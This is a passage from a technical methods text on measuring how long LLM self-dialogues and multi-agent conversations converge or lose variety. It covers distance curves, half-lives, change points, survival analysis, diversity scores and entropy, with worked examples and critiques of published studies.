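- *Jaccard distance* is one minus the share of distinct words that the messages have in common. "I like to go to the local bank" and "I like to go to the local library" share six of eight distinct words, so the distance is 0.25.
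- *BLEU distance* is one minus a score, borrowed from machine translation, for how many short word sequences of one message also occur in the other.
- *Change in coherence* first scores how well each message follows from the one before, using statistics on which words occur together, and then takes the difference between consecutive scores.

The first three distances fall when messages become more alike. The last, the change in coherence, can also be low when a conversation moves through new subjects with steady coherence. Maiti and colleagues found cosine distance the clearest signal of collapse, while coherence sometimes fluctuated before it flattened.

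To detect collapse automatically, they marked a run as converged when a distance stayed below a cutoff for three steps in a row. This prevents a single chance resemblance from counting as convergence, but a long run can still contain three low distances in a row by chance. Each of their runs has 50 messages, which gives 49 step distances. If each distance in a run that never settles had an independent 10% chance of falling below the cutoff, about 4% of such runs would still be marked as converged. If the chance were 20%, about 27% would be. The rule also doesn't require the distance to remain low afterwards, so a conversation that stays on one point for four messages and then moves on counts as converged.

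The rate of false alarms depends heavily on the cutoff, and Maiti and colleagues chose their cutoffs by comparing the results with runs they had labelled by hand. They report no test on held-out runs. A cutoff tuned on one set of runs will usually match the labels of those runs better than the labels of new runs. Choosing the cutoffs on 25 runs and testing them on the other 25 would have shown how well the rule generalises.

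The main result, 35 looping runs out of 50, comes from reading the transcripts, so it does not depend on the rule. The loops began anywhere from early in a run to its last few turns, and some collapses were gradual and others sudden.

### Estimating a half-life

For a gradual approach, the usual model is exponential decay towards a floor:

$$d(t) = d_{\text{end}} + (d_{\text{start}} - d_{\text{end}})\, e^{-kt}$$

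Here $d(t)$ is the chosen distance at turn $t$, and $k$ is the rate. The floor $d_{\text{end}}$ is rarely 0, because turns in a settled conversation are still some distance apart if their wording keeps changing. The half-life, the number of turns it takes for the gap between the current distance and the floor to halve, is $\ln 2 / k$.

Suppose a run's step distance starts at 0.60 and approaches 0.20 with $k = 0.1$. The half-life, the time it takes the gap between the distance and 0.20 to halve, is 0.693/0.1 = 6.9 turns. The distance is 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.368, or about 0.35, after 10 turns and 0.25 after three half-lives, or about 21 turns. The distance itself takes 13.9 turns to halve from 0.60 to 0.30, so a study should state which of the two times it reports.

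The floor and the rate are hard to estimate separately from a short run. Over the first ten turns, the curve above stays within 0.015 of one with a floor of 0 and a half-life of 12.7 turns. By turn 40, the curve above is at 0.21 and the zero-floor curve is at 0.07. Telling which is right requires a run long enough to flatten out.

This affects forecasts. Kong and colleagues fitted an exponential model to the first 50 rounds to predict where each model would level off. The average error was 0.060, which is large compared with a typical late distance of 0.192. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) fitted a decay to the changes between successive generations of a language model, each learning from the previous one's output. The fitted rate of 0.18 implies that 95% of the convergence is complete by generation 17. But the formula has no floor, so it assumes that change eventually stops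 and is not evidence that it does.

A program will return a half-life for any data, so the fit needs checking too. The usual check is $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a curve no better than a horizontal line at the average. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) fitted an exponential to the autocorrelation of one series (how closely the series resembles itself after a delay). The decay time was 60.9 hours, but $R^2$ was negative, which means a horizontal line would have fitted better. Removing a long-term trend brought the decay time below 24 hours.

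A high $R^2$ can also mislead if the curve is an average over runs. Wu and colleagues measured the share of characters that changed, averaged it over all 50 abstracts, and reported an $R^2$ of 0.990 for an exponential with $k = 0.923$, a half-life of about three-quarters of one rewrite. But an average can look the same whether runs settle gradually or drop suddenly at different times. If each run stayed at 0.60 and then fell to 0.20 in a single turn, with a 9.5% chance of falling at each turn, the average over many runs would follow the curve with $k = 0.1$ even though no run declined gradually. An analyst should therefore fit each run separately. Wu and colleagues also instructed GPT-5.5 to leave optimal sentences unchanged, which makes an early halt likely.

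Another way to estimate the rate is to plot each change in distance against the current distance. Under exponential decay, the points lie on a line that has slope $-(1 - e^{-k})$, or −0.095 for $k = 0.1$, and crosses zero at the floor. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) used this method on eight-turn rewriting tasks, measuring how far a model's next-word probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1. All the slopes were negative, which the paper interpreted as a restoring force that pulls conversations back to an equilibrium.

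Random noise around a constant level also gives a negative slope, because an unusually high value tends to precede a lower one. If no turn affects the next, the expected slope is −1 and the expected $R^2$ is 0.5. Dongre and colleagues found a slope of −1.049 and an $R^2$ of 0.494 for Llama 3.1 70B without reminders of its task. Their steepest slope, −2.444 for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, would mean that every deviation changes sign and grows by 44% at the next turn, so the conversation would be unstable. Noise is the likelier explanation, since each eight-turn run gives only seven changes. Their data do support the more modest finding that divergence stayed within a band over eight turns.

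### Finding a sudden drop

A half-life describes a gradual decline, so a change-point method fits better when a run falls into a loop in one turn. The method models the distance as staying around one level up to some turn and around another level afterwards, and it selects the turn that best separates the two.

Suppose the step distances are 0.50, 0.54, 0.46, 0.50, 0.06, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.04. For each possible split, the analyst averages the values on either side and adds up the squared differences from those averages:

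| Split | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|
| no split | 0.427 |
| after the third value | 0.173 |
| after the fourth value | 0.004 |
| after the fifth value | 0.158 |

The best split comes after the fourth value, where the level falls from 0.50 to 0.04. This two-level model has three adjustable numbers (the two levels and the time of the split), the same as the exponential, so the analyst can fit both and compare their errors directly.

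Some split will reduce the error even in pure noise. An analyst can test whether a reduction is larger than chance would produce by shuffling the distances many times and finding the best split each time. Passing this test shows that the order of the values matters, but not that the change was sudden, since a slow decline also passes. If a run may have several change points, the method needs a fixed penalty for each one it adds, because every addition lowers the error further.

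The meaning of a change point depends on which curve it appears in. When a conversation falls into a loop, its step distance drops and stays low. When it jumps from one steady subject to another, the step distance spikes once and then returns to its old level, while the seed distance usually moves to a new level. Searching only the step distances for a change of level could therefore miss the switch of subject.

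### Runs that had not settled when they stopped

Some runs reach the turn limit before they settle, which also complicates comparing how long different models or seeds take to settle. This happened in 15 of Maiti and colleagues' 50 runs. Leaving such runs out, or recording them as settled at the last turn, makes settling look faster than it is.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends, uses the partial information in these runs. A run that had not settled by turn 30 shows that its settling time is longer than 30 turns. Statisticians call such a run right-censored. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of runs still unsettled after turn $t$ is

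$$S(t) = \prod_{u \le t} \left(1 - \frac{s_u}{n_u}\right)$$

where $s_u$ is the number of runs that settle at turn $u$ and $n_u$ is the number still unsettled and under observation just before it.

In an example with ten runs and a limit of 30 turns, two runs settle at turn 8 and three at turn 15. A technical fault stops one unsettled run at turn 20. Another run settles at turn 25, and three are still unsettled at the limit. After turn 8, $S$ is 8/10 = 0.8. At turn 15, three of the eight remaining runs settle, so $S$ falls to 0.8 × 5/8 = 0.5. At turn 25, one of the four runs still under observation settles, so $S$ falls to 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.375.

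The median settling time is 15 turns, when $S$ reaches 0.5. If fewer than half the runs had settled, the data would give no median. The area under the curve up to turn 30 is 20.5, the average number of turns a run spends unsettled within that limit. Averaging only the six runs that settled would give 14.3.

To compare conditions, analysts often model the hazard, which is the chance that a run settles at a given turn if it has not settled before. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, estimated the hazard of a different event, a model claiming a small reward instead of waiting for a larger one. The model could claim at any of 20 steps, and 17.6% of the 84,540 runs ended in a claim. They fitted a logistic regression with a separate baseline for each step and terms for the model and the conditions. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) uses the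 same kind of hazard for the first wrong answer a model gives under pressure, and treats conversations without an error by round 8 as censored. For self-dialogues, the regression could include terms for the model and the subject of the seed.

A conversation that has settled can start changing again, whereas claiming a reward ends the run. In Wu and colleagues' experiment at the default sampling temperature, 94% of runs contained a rewrite that changed nothing, but only 56% left the text unchanged at the tenth rewrite, so at least 38% stopped changing and later resumed. An analyst should define the event as, for example, the first of five consecutive steps with little change, and report separately how many runs later leave that state. With that definition and a limit of 30 turns, a run can count as having settled no later than turn 26, so runs that haven't settled by then are censored at that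 turn.

The method also assumes that a run's stopping time is unrelated to how close the run was to settling. This holds for technical faults but may not hold for farewells. The Claude Opus 4 instances' early farewells, for example, came at a stage that longer runs passed through on the way to bliss. Treating those runs as ordinary censored ones means assuming that, without the farewell, they would have gone on like the rest. An analyst can instead count farewells as a separate outcome that competes with settling.

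Letting the model decide when it has settled creates a similar difficulty. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes 54 runs in which models repeatedly revised their own instructions. In 31 of them, the model declared that it had converged. One Claude Opus 4.5 run stopped when the model declared this at the tenth revision, so it is unknown whether another revision would have changed anything. A GPT-4o run continued for 101 revisions. After the first ten or so, its instructions stayed mostly between 200 and 300 words long, but their content kept changing.

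## Measuring the loss of variety in wording and meaning

Unlike a distance curve, which follows a run turn by turn, a diversity measure summarises a group of turns in one number. An analyst can then compare, for example, the first ten turns of a run with the last ten. A run can lose variety in wording while keeping variety in meaning, or the reverse. Lexical measures assess variety in wording by counting words and phrases, while semantic measures assess variety in meaning using embeddings.

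### Vocabulary and the length of turns

The simplest lexical measure is the type-token ratio:

$$\text{TTR} = \frac{V}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of words in a text and $V$ is the number of different words. The ratio is 1 if no word occurs twice. It falls as a text gets longer, because any speaker soon has to reuse words such as "the". Turns in self-dialogues often get shorter, which by itself raises the ratio.

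The following invented exchange has one version with long turns and another in which each speaker stops after the first clause:

| | Long turns | Short turns |
|---|---|---|
| First speaker | "The dough needs time, and the oven needs heat." | "The dough needs time." |
| Second speaker | "The baker needs sleep, and the dough needs the night." | "The baker needs sleep." |
| Different words / all words | 10 / 19 | 6 / 8 |
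| Type-token ratio | 0.53 | 0.75 |

The speakers build their sentences the same way in both versions, but the short one scores much higher. The ratio can therefore rise as a conversation becomes more repetitive, if its turns also get shorter. A turn consisting of one folded-hands emoji has a ratio of 1, so averaging the ratios of individual turns would give the highest possible score to an ending in which every turn is that emoji.

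The remedy is to compare samples with the same number of words. The first eight words of the long version contain six different words, so their ratio is also 0.75. The moving-average type-token ratio uses the whole text in this way. It takes every window of $w$ consecutive words, counts the different words $V_i$ in each, and averages:

$$\text{MATTR} = \frac{1}{N-w+1} \sum_{i=1}^{N-w+1} \frac{V_i}{w}$$

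With $w = 8$, the long version has twelve windows, each with six or seven different words, and the average ratio is 0.79. Real analyses use longer windows, such as 50 words, but the window can't be longer than the shortest sample.

The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) reflects how long a text continues before it becomes repetitive. The analyst adds words one at a time until the type-token ratio falls below a threshold, usually 0.72, records the length of that stretch, and starts again at the next word. MTLD is the average length of the stretches over one pass forwards and one backwards. If a run repeats "A good loaf takes time" endlessly, the ratio falls to 5/7 = 0.71 at the seventh word, so MTLD is 7. Ordinary prose usually stays above the threshold for dozens of words.

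Both corrections detect repetition only within a short stretch of text. If two speakers keep repeating the same 120-word exchange, no 50-word window contains two copies of it, so the moving average stays high. A fixed-length sample also covers more turns when the turns are shorter. The last 100 words of a run may be one turn or fifty, so a study should report the number of turns in each sample as well as the number of words.

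### Repeated phrases and compression

An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ consecutive words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a text divided by the total number of n-grams. Ten repetitions of "A good loaf takes time" contain 48 three-word sequences, of which only 5 are different, so distinct-3 is 0.10. A larger $n$ makes it easier to tell a loop from the ordinary reuse of common words. Distinct-n also falls as a text gets longer, so comparisons need samples of equal size.

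Self-BLEU compares every turn with every other turn. It uses BLEU, the score for shared word sequences that Maiti and colleagues applied to consecutive messages:

$$\text{self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \text{BLEU}(x_i, x_j)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the turns. Because it includes all pairs, it responds to a phrase that returns after ten turns as well as to one that returns at once. Higher values mean less variety.

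A compression program offers a quicker way to find repetition. When a string of characters occurs again, the program gzip stores a short pointer to the earlier copy instead of the string itself. The compression ratio is

$$\text{CR} = \frac{\text{size of the text}}{\text{size of the compressed text}}$$

so a higher ratio means more repetition.

Shaib, Govindarajan and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, compared these and other lexical scores on 500 news articles, the summaries that journalists had written for them, and summaries by six language models. They then cut the texts for each article to the length of the shortest and computed the scores again. A selection of their compression ratios shows how much length matters:

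| Texts | Average length in words | Ratio at full length | Ratio at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 452 | 2.62 | 2.27 |
| Journalists' summaries | 52 | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| StableLM | 133 | 2.72 | 2.39 |
| Mistral | 115 | 2.50 | 2.32 |
| Llama 2 | 107 | 2.54 | 2.96 |
| GPT-4 | 55 | 2.36 | 2.29 |

The articles appear more repetitive than the summaries of five of the six models at full length, but are less repetitive than those of all six when compared at equal length. An analyst who compares early and late turns without controlling for length could likewise get the direction of change wrong.

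Llama 2 is the only source in the table whose ratio rose when the texts were cut. This may be because many of its summaries share a stock opening, which makes up more of a shortened text. Which part of a text is kept therefore matters too. Shaib and colleagues warn that cutting long texts discards any repetition near the end, where self-dialogues tend to loop. To measure endings, an analyst should compare, for instance, the last 200 words of each run with 200 words from its beginning.

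Many of the lexical scores were redundant. The compression ratio correlated at least moderately with nearly all the others, though self-BLEU was one of the exceptions. Shaib and colleagues recommend reporting text length along with four scores: the compression ratio, self-BLEU, a compression ratio for parts of speech, and a self-repetition score based on how many other texts contain each of a text's four-word sequences.

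The part-of-speech ratio is the compression ratio of a text after each word is replaced with its grammatical category, such as noun or verb. It rises when speakers repeat sentence patterns, even with new words. At equal length, it was 5.38 to 5.63 for the six models and 5.18 to 5.25 for the human texts. In self-dialogues, it could help detect a manner of speaking, such as a series of numbered plans, that ordinary phrase counts miss.

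### Average distance and the Vendi score

The most common semantic measure is the mean pairwise distance, the average cosine distance between all pairs of turns in a window:

$$\text{MPD} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} D(e_i, e_j)$$

It is easy to compute and explain, but it changes little as a conversation goes from many subjects to several. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, follows the number of subjects more closely. It expresses variety as an effective number of different items, so a score of 5 means the turns are as varied as five completely dissimilar ones.

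The table compares the two measures on windows of ten turns. For simplicity, turns on the same subject have identical embeddings, and turns on different subjects have embeddings at distance 1 from each other.

| Ten turns | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten subjects | 1.00 | 10 |
| Five subjects, two turns each | 0.89 | 5 |
| Two subjects, five turns each | 0.56 | 2 |
| One subject | 0.00 | 1 |

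Losing half the subjects lowers the mean distance by only 11%, because most pairs of turns still concern different subjects.

To calculate the Vendi score, the analyst puts the cosine similarities of all pairs of turns into a table with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, including each turn's similarity of 1 with itself, and divides every entry by $n$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ of this matrix add up to 1. Each is the share of the turns' content that lies along one of $n$ perpendicular directions. The score is the exponential of their Shannon entropy:

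$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

where a term with $\lambda_i = 0$ counts as 0.

For two turns with a similarity of 0.8, the matrix is

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9 and (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.1. The entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325, and the score is $e^{0.325} \approx 1.38$. The two turns therefore count as about 1.4 items.

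If nine of ten turns are identical and one is unrelated, the eigenvalues are also 0.9 and 0.1, with eight zeros, and the score is also 1.38. A low score can therefore come from slight differences among all the turns or from one completely different turn. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023) extends the score to a family of scores that weight rare items differently. The version of order 2, $1/\sum \lambda_i^2$, gives less weight to the odd turn and scores the ten turns at 1.22. The version of order 0 counts the nonzero eigenvalues and gives 2. Reporting more than one order shows how much a result depends on a few unusual turns.

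The score is lower when the embedding model gives even unrelated turns high similarity. If ten unrelated turns all have a similarity of 0.7 with one another, one eigenvalue is 0.73 and the other nine are 0.03, so the score is 3.2 instead of the 10 it would be if their similarities were zero. An analyst can compute the score for ten turns, one from each of ten unrelated conversations, and use it as the upper reference point. The score cannot exceed the number of turns, so the windows being compared need equal numbers of turns, as well as turns of similar length.

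A settled conversation's score may also stay above 1 because the speakers differ. Two speakers with fixed, unrelated roles give a score of 2, however long they talk. Computing the score for each speaker separately shows whether this is the reason.

### Effective and intrinsic dimension

Some analysts ask along how many directions the turns vary. The effective dimension, also known as the participation ratio, uses the eigenvalues $\gamma_i$ of the covariance matrix of the embeddings, which are the variances along perpendicular directions:

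$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \gamma_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \gamma_i^2}$$

The effective dimension is 3 if the turns vary equally along three directions and not at all along others. The formula is the same as for the Vendi score of order 2, except that the covariance matrix describes deviations from the average turn. As a result, effective dimension measures how the variation is spread across directions, not how large it is.

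Take four turns with embeddings (1, 0.5, 0), (1, −0.5, 0), (1, 0, 0.5) and (1, 0, −0.5), and then shrink every 0.5 to 0.1:

| Measure | Deviations of 0.5 | Deviations of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Vendi score | 1.89 | 1.06 |
| Effective dimension | 2 | 2 |

The turns have become almost identical, but the effective dimension is still 2. A run that has settled but whose wording still varies slightly in many directions can even have a higher effective dimension than a run that moves along a line from one subject to another. Effective dimension is therefore a poor measure of convergence unless the analyst also reports how far apart the turns are.

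Effective dimension treats the variation as lying along straight lines. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a set of points even if they lie on a curved surface. The two-nearest-neighbour method, TwoNN, estimates it from the distance $r_1$ between each point and its nearest neighbour and the distance $r_2$ to its second nearest. In a cloud of dimension $d$ and even density, the number of points within distance $r$ grows in proportion to $r^d$. When $d$ is large, points become more numerous very quickly with distance, so the second neighbour is barely further away than the nearest. One standard estimate is

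$$d = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln(r_{2,i}/r_{1,i})}$$

If the second neighbour is typically 1.1 times as far away as the first, the estimate is 1/ln 1.1 = 10.5. If it is typically twice as far away, the estimate is 1.4. Like the effective dimension, the estimate stays the same if all distances shrink by the same proportion.

Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025), in *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, applied this method to groups of different models with a shared task. Groups of two, three or five models read 500 online comments and gave each comment a short label for its theme. The models then discussed and revised their labels for one to five rounds, using one-sentence summaries of the earlier messages. After the last round, each model wrote a final label. The experiment produced 7,500 discussions. Parfenova and colleagues pooled the labels of all models at each stage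 and estimated the intrinsic dimension of the pool.

| Models in the group | Dimension before discussion | Dimension of final labels | Largest drop between stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.55 | 13.11 | 1.72, at the final labels |
| 3 | 7.94 | 0.64 | 4.63, in the first round |
| 5 | 7.66 | 0.42 | 3.75, in the first round |

Average cosine similarity rose only slightly over the same stages. Parfenova and colleagues conclude that discussion compresses the meaning of the labels more than similarity scores show.

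Duplicate labels are a likelier explanation for much of the drop. With the estimate above, a dimension of 0.42 implies that the second-nearest label is typically about eleven times as far away as the nearest. Near-copies produce gaps like this, which would be strange for varied labels. In both discussions that the paper presents in detail, all five models ended with the same label. Copies may also explain why larger groups started with lower dimensions. In one example, two of the five models proposed "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes" before the discussion began. Removing duplicates before estimating the dimension would show how much of the drop remains.

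The pooled estimate also mixes two kinds of convergence. Models may come to agree about each comment while different comments keep different labels, or the labels may become more similar across comments. If five models agree on every comment, the pool consists of 500 tight groups, and the two nearest neighbours of almost every label belong to its own group. The estimated dimension would then fall sharply even if no two comments had similar labels.

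The paper's separate curves for individual models help here because each covers one model's labels across all the comments. In the groups of three, the pooled dimension fell by more than half in the first round. One model's own dimension rose in the third round and then returned to its starting level, while the other two models' dimensions changed less. These results fit agreement about each comment better than a theme common to all comments. The curves in groups of five were less regular, with two sharp drops for Mistral. The study is good evidence that models labelling comments together adopt one another's words, but it provides little evidence about where open-ended self-dialogues go.

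### How well the measures match known variety

Testing a diversity measure requires texts whose variety is known independently. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, asked crowd workers to write sets of responses with either high or low variety of content. In both cases they asked for different words in every response, so a measure that counts words should give both kinds of set similar scores. This design isolates the case where a conversation restates one idea in new words.

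More recent tests replace human judgements with data that are easier to collect. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) used a language model to rate the diversity of sets of sentences that models had written from given concepts. Measures based on content agreed with these ratings better than measures based on wording, which gave high scores even to randomly generated sentences. A high lexical score in a self-dialogue may therefore reflect text that has broken down into odd word combinations rather than varied content. Because a language model supplied the ratings, the test does not establish how well any measure matches people's judgements.

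Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures of diversity without using ratings. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, controlling the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, and how many broader fields the topics came from. They then checked whether each measure ranked the sets in the right order, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking.

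The Vendi score averaged 0.77 over the three kinds of variation, and a measure called graph entropy had the highest average, 0.88. The average for mean pairwise distance was about half its average on simulated data, and Su and colleagues advise against using this measure. Its performance also depended on the embedding model, as it ranked the number of topics poorly with two of the three models tested and reasonably well with the other.

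Graph entropy is nevertheless unsuitable for measuring whether a conversation settles. It converts each text's distances to the other texts into shares of their total and computes the entropy of those shares. Shrinking all distances by the same factor leaves the shares unchanged, so four turns that are each 0.8 apart have the same graph entropy as four turns that are each 0.05 apart. This did little harm in the benchmark, where the topics stayed far apart and the number of sentences was fixed, but in a self-dialogue the measure needs to detect shrinking distances. The Vendi score, which Su and colleagues rank second as a general choice, falls when distances shrink.

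Their sets are also a thousand times larger than a window of ten turns and consist of single sentences, so the rankings may not carry over to conversations. Testing this with people would be fairly easy, because ten turns are short enough to read. An analyst could show readers pairs of windows, ask which is more varied, and count how often each measure matches their choices. The instructions would need to distinguish diversity from quality, because people tend to confuse the two when judging texts, as Shaib and colleagues note.

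### Paraphrases, loops and conversations that keep to their subject

Lexical and semantic measures give different results when a conversation keeps restating one idea. Suppose the last four turns of the bread run are "Bread needs time", "A loaf cannot be rushed", "Patience makes good dough" and "Slow baking rewards waiting". They contain 16 words, all different. If every pair has a similarity of 0.9, their Vendi score is only 1.42. The table compares them with two other endings, using 16 words for each type-token ratio:

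| Last four turns | Type-token ratio | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated remarks with no word in common | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Four paraphrases of one idea | 1.00 | 1.42 |
| "A good loaf takes time", four times | 0.31 | 1.00 |

Lexical measures detect only the loop, whereas the Vendi score is low for both the loop and the paraphrases. High lexical diversity with low semantic diversity therefore suggests that the models are repeating the same ideas in new words.

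Chu, Chen and Nakayama (2024), in *Exploring and Controlling Diversity in LLM-Agent Conversation*, give real examples of the two kinds of measure disagreeing. They chose 20 dialogues from one day of an earlier simulation, in which a language model generates the conversations between characters in a small community. They had Llama 3 8B generate each dialogue ten times from the same starting information. They measured variety by the average cosine similarity between the ten versions and by the distinct-n of all ten together.

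In one comparison, they removed most of the background information from the prompt and renamed the characters Harry Potter and Severus Snape. Distinct-3 rose from 0.706 to 0.761 because words such as "potion" and "wizard" entered the dialogues. The average similarity stayed at 0.693, so the new vocabulary hardly changed how much the versions differed in meaning.

In another test, Chu and colleagues reversed the order in which the prompt presented its information, and the characters began to repeat the same round of conversation. Distinct-3 fell from 0.535 to 0.191, but the average similarity between the ten versions also fell, from 0.789 to 0.747. They attribute this to the repetition amplifying differences between the versions, which tended to get stuck in different loops. An analyst who looked only at distinct-3 would have reported a severe loss of variety and missed that the dialogues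 had become less alike.

The paper also found that variety declined over the simulated day. This was an early warning that long simulations become less varied, but the finding concerns repeated versions of the same dialogue, not the turns within one dialogue. Characters had more memories later in the day, and memories narrowed what they said. The average similarity was 0.791 with the full prompt, 0.736 without the memories, and 0.511 without any background information. Variety may therefore have declined because all ten versions shared more information as the day went on, even if the model had no tendency to return to particular themes.

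Even a reliable semantic score has a basic limit when an analyst applies it to one run. Low variety of meaning also describes a conversation that simply stays on its subject, even though nothing has collapsed. The six reference cases show how little the scores from a single run can separate:

| Case | Variety of wording in late turns | Variety of meaning in late turns |
|---|---|---|
| Private loop | low | low |
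| Shared loop | low | low |
| Fixed subject | high | low |
| Shared theme | high | low |
| Shared manner | fairly high | low |
| Wandering | high | high |

Comparing the variety of early and late turns can miss a complete change of theme. If two models discuss bread for ten turns and then praise each other for ten turns, variety of meaning is low at both ends of the run. The score may rise in the middle and then return to its starting level, so the analyst would find no loss of variety.

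The Vendi score is more informative when the analyst pools late turns from different seeds. For example, an analyst might take one late turn from each of ten runs whose seeds concern unrelated subjects. If unrelated turns have a similarity near 0, the score of these ten turns is near 10 when every run has kept to its own subject or fallen into its own loop. The score is near 1 when all the runs have reached the same theme, even if no two turns share a phrase.

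## Measuring the entropy of turns, topics and endings

The Vendi score works from degrees of similarity between turns. When an analyst instead sorts items into separate categories, such as words or topics, the usual measure of variety is Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of items in category $k$, and entropy is measured in bits. Entropy is 0 if all items fall into one category. If the items are spread evenly over $K$ categories, it is $\log_2 K$, so eight equally common categories give 3 bits.

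A statement such as "the entropy of the conversation fell" means little unless the analyst says which items were measured, because entropy can fall for one kind of item while it rises for another. The items can be the words in a turn, the topics of a run's turns, the steps from one topic to the next, or the endings of many runs.

### Words within a turn

Word entropy is calculated from each different word's share of the words in a turn. A turn of 8 words can have at most 3 bits of entropy and a turn of 256 words at most 8 bits, so word entropy tends to fall as turns get shorter. Turn length also affects the type-token ratio, which tends to rise in shorter turns, so comparisons using either measure need samples of equal length.

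Word entropy can also fall when people talk. *Communication and action predictability* describes pairs of people who talked while playing a cooperative game in repeated blocks. The entropy of each player's words was highest in the first block, declined, and levelled off from the seventh block. The number of different words followed the same pattern. Players who have agreed on a routine need fewer words, so the fall may reflect efficient coordination.

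In other cases wording becomes more varied while meaning narrows. In their three-way conversations, Kong and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how often a model picks improbable words. Raising it from 0 to 2 increased the number of different words used by the model Phi-4 about 36-fold, but the average cosine distance between separate runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02. The distance probably fell because text at the highest setting is close to random words, and the embedding model gives all such text similar embeddings.

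### Topic labels within a run

To measure the variety of topics, an analyst first labels each turn, either by having a person or a language model choose from a fixed list or by grouping turns with similar embeddings. Another method, latent Dirichlet allocation, describes each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. Kong and colleagues used it as a check that does not depend on an embedding model.

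Suppose seven of a run's ten turns are about bread, and the other three are about beer, monasteries and taxes. The entropy is

$$-0.7 \log_2 0.7 - 3 \times 0.1 \log_2 0.1 = 0.36 + 1.00 = 1.36 \text{ bits}$$

Ten turns with ten different labels would have $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits.

The measured entropy depends on how specific the labels are. Thirty turns about baking have an entropy of 0 if the only suitable label is "bread", but can have several bits if the labels are as specific as "flour", "yeast" and "oven temperature". Analysts should therefore choose one list of labels before comparing runs.

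### Why small samples give too little entropy

The simplest estimate of entropy, called the plug-in estimate, puts the observed shares into the entropy formula. It is too low on average. For example, a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If someone tosses the coin twice, the estimate is 0 bits when the tosses agree and 1 bit when they differ. Each happens half the time, so the estimate averages 0.5 bits. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, prove that the average plug-in estimate is never higher than the true entropy.

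The Miller–Madow correction adds

$$\frac{K-1}{2N}$$

to the estimate, where $N$ is the number of items and $K$ the number of categories. Nobody knows how many topics a conversation could have reached, so in practice $K$ is the number of different categories in the sample, as in *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023). The correction is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. For the ten turns with four labels, it is 3/20 = 0.15 nats, or 0.22 bits, which raises the estimate from 1.36 to about 1.57 bits.

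The correction can also change the difference between two estimates. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) measured the entropy of five sampled answers at each step of a model's reasoning. According to the paper, the correction cancels out when comparing two steps that have the same number of different answers. But a run that is settling usually loses labels. If an early window has ten labels in ten turns and a late one has four, as in the two examples above, the raw entropy falls by 2.0 bits and the corrected entropy by 2.4, so the raw figures would understate the drop.

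Ten turns are too few for the correction to be reliable. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) bounds the corrected estimate's error only for samples with at least 15 items per category, or 60 turns for four topics. There are better estimators for larger samples. When Arora and colleagues tested several on word frequencies in five languages, all but one had smaller errors than the plug-in estimate at every sample size, from 100 words to 100,000.

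### Transitions from one topic to the next

Topic entropy ignores order. Five turns about bread followed by five turns of thanks have the same entropy as strict alternation between the two. Transition entropy measures how uncertain the next topic is when the current one is known:

$$H_{\text{trans}} = -\sum_a p(a) \sum_b p(b \mid a) \log_2 p(b \mid a)$$

Here $p(a)$ is the share of transitions that start from topic $a$, and $p(b \mid a)$ is the share of those that lead to topic $b$. The table gives both entropies for runs of ten turns, with B for bread and T for thanks.

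| Topics in order | Topic entropy | Transition entropy |
|---|---|---|
| BBBBBTTTTT | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| BTBTBTBTBT | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| BTTBBBTBTT | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Ten different topics | 3.32 | 0.00 |

The last row results from too little data. Each topic occurs only once, so at most one topic can follow it, which makes a wandering run look perfectly predictable. Even with four topics there are 16 possible transitions, and a run of ten turns contains only nine transitions.

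Analysts therefore need either long runs or transitions pooled from many runs. A pooled table also shows which topics runs seldom leave. If a turn about thanks is followed by another in 95% of cases, a run that reaches this topic stays there for 20 turns on average. If runs from many different seeds also enter it, the topic behaves like an attractor.

### Endings and the seeds they came from

Measuring the entropy of endings requires many runs. Suppose an analyst starts the same number of runs from each of eight seeds, each run settles on one subject, and the analyst labels every ending. The following table gives the entropy, in bits, for four possible outcomes.

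| Outcome | Topic entropy of each run's late turns | Entropy of all endings | Average entropy of endings from one seed | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each seed leads to its own subject | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
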